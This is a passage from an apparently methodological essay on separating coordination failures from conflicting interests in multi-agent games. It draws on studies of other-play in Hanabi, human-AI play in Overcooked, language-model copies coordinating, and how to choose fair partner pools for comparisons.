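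Affonso's most informative comparison is between rounds of a single game, where the moves and payoffs stay the same and only the number of rounds left changes. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 per cent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. It evidently could cooperate, and stopped when cooperating no longer benefited it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, which may reflect either a commitment to cooperating or a failure to account for the game ending.

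*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to 24 mixed-motive games. Eleven models and 50 people played them both in silence and with messages, with the payoffs unchanged. Adding a third run with pooled payoffs would also test the effect of conflicting interests. If messages improved the joint payoff about as much as pooling did, the players had probably needed information or reassurance. If only pooling helped, conflicting interests would be the more likely cause of the lower joint payoff.

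## Which partners should the control be played with?

A coordination score belongs to a pair of players, so the same agent can score perfectly with one partner and zero with another. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two players separately choose one of ten levers and earn a point if their choices match. Suppose one population has settled on lever 3 and another on lever 7. Partners from the same population always match, but partners from different populations never do, although they would match 10 per cent of the time by choosing at random.

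In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself or partners trained alongside it, while in cross-play it plays with separately trained or unfamiliar partners. If the two players have different roles, the cross-play score is the average over both role assignments. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes a large gap between the self-play and cross-play scores as a sign that agents rely on arbitrary conventions from training.

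These conventions can distort both shortfalls. Suppose two skippers can fish together only if they tune to the same one of ten radio channels. Skippers from one harbour always use channel 3, and those from another always use channel 7. A pair on the same channel lands 100 tonnes if they share the catch and 80 if each keeps their own. A pair on different channels lands nothing.

| Partners | Shared catch (control) | Separate catches (original) |
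|---|---|---|
| From the same harbour | 100 | 80 |
| Drawn equally from both harbours | 50 | 40 |

With a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100, partners from the same harbour have a coordination shortfall of zero and a conflict shortfall of 20 per cent. With partners from both harbours, the shortfalls are 50 and 10 per cent. If an experimenter runs the control within one harbour and the original across both, the control scores 100 and the original scores 40. The coordination shortfall is then zero and the conflict shortfall is 60 per cent, because the whole loss from mismatched channels counts as conflict. If every partner in the original came from the other harbour, the conflict shortfall would be 100 per cent. The opposite mistake, running the control across both harbours and the original within one, gives scores of 50 and 80 and makes conflict seem to improve the result.

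Either row of the table gives a fair comparison. Which one to use depends on whether the agents will work with familiar partners or strangers.

### Hanabi and other-play

Researchers often study coordination with strangers in Hanabi, a card game in which the whole team shares one score. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and try to build five coloured stacks in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. Because hints are scarce, regular partners give them extra meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to tell a partner to play their first card.

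Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with one learning method, varying only their networks and random starting points. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners (self-play) and 2.52 with one another (cross-play). The maximum score is 25, so the coordination shortfall was 4 per cent in self-play and 90 per cent in cross-play. In one pairing, an agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

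Their remedy, other-play, uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. During training, each agent sees the colours through its own random relabelling. A secret meaning for "blue" then stops working, because the partner may see the same card as red. In mathematical terms, the agent looks for the strategy with the highest average score

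E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the score, π₁ and π₂ are the strategies for the two roles, and φ is a relabelling chosen at random.

Suppose one of the ten levers now pays only 0.9 points for a match, while the other nine still pay 1. Self-play agents choose one of the nine. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so two agents that were trained separately will match a ninth of the time and earn 0.11 on average. Other-play agents choose the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one they can both identify.

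In Hanabi, other-play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and hardly changed the self-play score. Agents that also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable reached 22.07 in cross-play, compared with 17.65 for agents that learned this without other-play.

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with each of two bots. The members averaged 15.75 points with an other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play bot. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting points. A high score with agents trained the same way is therefore weak evidence that a bot can work with strangers.

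Wolski and colleagues tested whether other-play has the same weakness. They wrote 22 versions of an other-play program for a different cooperative game, varying technical details that independent developers might choose differently, and kept the 11 whose agents were competent in self-play. These agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from their own version and 4.85 with partners from the others. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one game, and all the agents used the same general method.

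Later methods need less help from the designer. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), for example, agents discover useful symmetries for themselves. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best methods now score above 24 in Hanabi with unfamiliar partners, while experienced human players score above 20. The strongest language-model agents in a recent benchmark averaged about 15, even with a more lenient scoring rule and software that worked out some deductions for them.

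### Overcooked with people

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate for 20 points. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues trained some agents with other agents and one with a simple model of human play, built from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. They then tested the agents with 60 people in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two.

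One self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot. When its human partner started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. Their conventions may have clashed, or the agent may have failed because it had never encountered this situation in training. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, but acknowledged that training in a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss.

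Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, tested this by training ten agents in the usual way and another ten that started their practice games in situations that arose when different agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the agents could not develop shared conventions. In two kitchens, even ordinary agents did about as well with strangers as with themselves. The average scores in the other three were:

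| Kitchen | Usual training: self-play | Usual training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Counter Circuit, varied starts reduced the gap from 104 points to 44. So more than half of the gap, which had looked like the result of clashing conventions, came from a failure to handle unfamiliar situations.

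Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which only one cook can see the recipe and must convey it to the other. In the simplest one, ordinary agents scored 154 with themselves and −55 with strangers, because wrong dishes lost points. Varied starts raised the score with strangers only to −17, and other-play raised it to 4, so conventions do matter in this kitchen.

Training with more varied partners also helps agents work with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents. Only the agent trained to handle several conventions beat the average for playing with an expert human, and the margin was barely significant. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the partners and the kitchens during training. Their agent played with 73 people in two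 kitchens it had not trained in, and it outscored five other agents, including four that had trained in those kitchens.

### Copies of a language model

Two copies of a language model can match each other's choices without thinking about each other at all. In the April 2026 experiment with cities described earlier, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 16 models with 301 people on twelve such questions, including naming a colour and a letter. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for matching a partner's answer, or for avoiding it. The table shows how often two answers were the same:

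| Pair | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies matched far more often than people did, but most of this agreement occurred without any reward. When the task was to differ, this similarity worked against them, and copies failed about seven times as often as people. In the extreme case, Gemma3-27B, copies agreed 92 per cent of the time with no reward, 92 per cent when rewarded for matching and 93 per cent when rewarded for differing. Its coordination shortfall would be 8 per cent in a matching game and 93 per cent in an avoiding game, though it behaved almost identically in both.

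Most models responded to the rewards. The number 1 made up 5.8 per cent of their answers when they could name any positive number, but 78.8 per cent when they had to match. They could also have differed more often, since copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time when told to list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random.

The main prompt described the partner only as "another LLM". Telling models they were playing with a copy of themselves changed agreement rates by about 2 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant.

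Sameness helps less when partners have different roles. Hayler and colleagues used a game in which Alice saw a cat or a dog and her partner Bob had to identify it. A correct guess earned the pair 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. Alice could switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall and show Bob the animal. Either player could also end the game and take a point or less. The light works only if both players agree on what it means, so strangers do best to remove the wall and earn a guaranteed 5 points.

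As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2 as Bob took it to mean "dog", and each treated its own reading as the natural one. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time by default, but only about 5 per cent of the time when told that its partner was an identical instance. In the latter case, it turned the light on for both animals, so the light gave Bob no information. GPT-5.2 apparently acted as if its copy would share its convention, although it had none.

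When told to avoid arbitrary conventions, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each scored 5 points playing with copies of themselves, up from 4.50 and −0.75 respectively. But in a similar ten-round game, the same instruction lowered Grok's score from 95.8 to 50, because the agents kept choosing the safe option instead of developing a code.

An experimenter can test how much a model's score depends on its partners being copies of itself by replacing one copy with a different model and adding a condition with no reward for coordinating. A developer who will deploy only copies of one model can count their similarity as a real advantage, but it won't help those copies work with other developers' agents.

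### Using the same partners in both versions

Some evaluations already test agents with unfamiliar partners. Melting Pot, a suite of simulated worlds that DeepMind released in 2021, places newly trained agents among "background" agents they have not encountered before. The newly trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents with diverse partners in scenarios ranging from negotiation to collective action. Smith and colleagues describe its aim as measuring how well an agent finds and uses opportunities for mutual gain.

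Melting Pot scores the newcomers by their own average reward, so an agent can score well by exploiting trusting partners. To calculate the two shortfalls, an experimenter would have to add up the original payoffs of all the players, including the background agents.

The experimenter should choose the partners before running either version of the game. Each tested agent can then play with every partner in both versions, in each role and on the same maps. Subtracting one version's score from the other's for each partner before averaging prevents an unusually good or bad partner from affecting only one side of the comparison.

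A partner too incompetent to play should be dropped from both versions or neither, since dropping it only from the control would raise the control score and exaggerate the effect of conflict. Using many pairings does not make up for having few agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but one weak agent affects nine of them. When estimating uncertainty, Wolski and colleagues avoid this problem by using each agent in only one pairing per comparison.

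A partner pool can also be too uniform. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen where onion soup is the more efficient choice, so every partner trained for points makes onion soup. An agent that had practised with such partners spoiled a person's plan to make tomato soup. For Hanabi, *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) offers partners modelled on more than 100,000 games between people. Its organisers run these partners on their own server, which makes it harder for developers to tailor agents to them.

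### Partners that do not change with the payoffs

Even an identical pool does not guarantee a fair comparison, because trained reinforcement-learning partners keep their strategies when the rewards change. Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an agent that maximises whatever payoff it receives. It cooperates in the shared-payoff control and defects in the original. With 6 as the ceiling and 2 as the floor, its results depend on the partner:

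| Partner | Control score | Original score | Coordination shortfall | Conflict shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also maximises its own payoff | 6 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| Always defects | 5 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| Always cooperates | 6 | 5 | 0% | 25% |

The tested agent plays perfectly in all three cases. A partner trained in the original game may behave like the one that always defects, bringing the conflict into the control. A partner trained on shared rewards may behave like the one that always cooperates, which lowers the conflict shortfall from 100 to 25 per cent. The partner trained on shared rewards may also meet situations it never saw in training, such as an orchard that a greedy neighbour has stripped bare, and respond in ways that are neither selfish nor generous.

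Training separate partners for each version gives them suitable motives, but they may develop different conventions. In the fishing example, partners trained for the control might settle on channel 3 and those trained for the original on channel 7. The experimenter could instead train each partner on both versions, with a signal showing which rewards apply, and check that it uses the same channel in both.

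An experimenter can change a language model partner's goal by changing its instructions, but the new wording may also change the conventions the model follows. Hayler and colleagues found that relabelling the light signals or translating the game into German changed how several models played, even though the payoffs stayed the same. People can also understand new payoffs, but they carry over what they learn from one version to the next. Carroll and colleagues noticed that their participants gradually learned to work around the agents' habits, so the order of the versions matters here, as it did in the public goods games.

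Before testing new agents, an experimenter can have the partners play one another in both versions of the game. Partners that still defect or get stuck when they share their payoffs will lower the control score of any agent paired with them.
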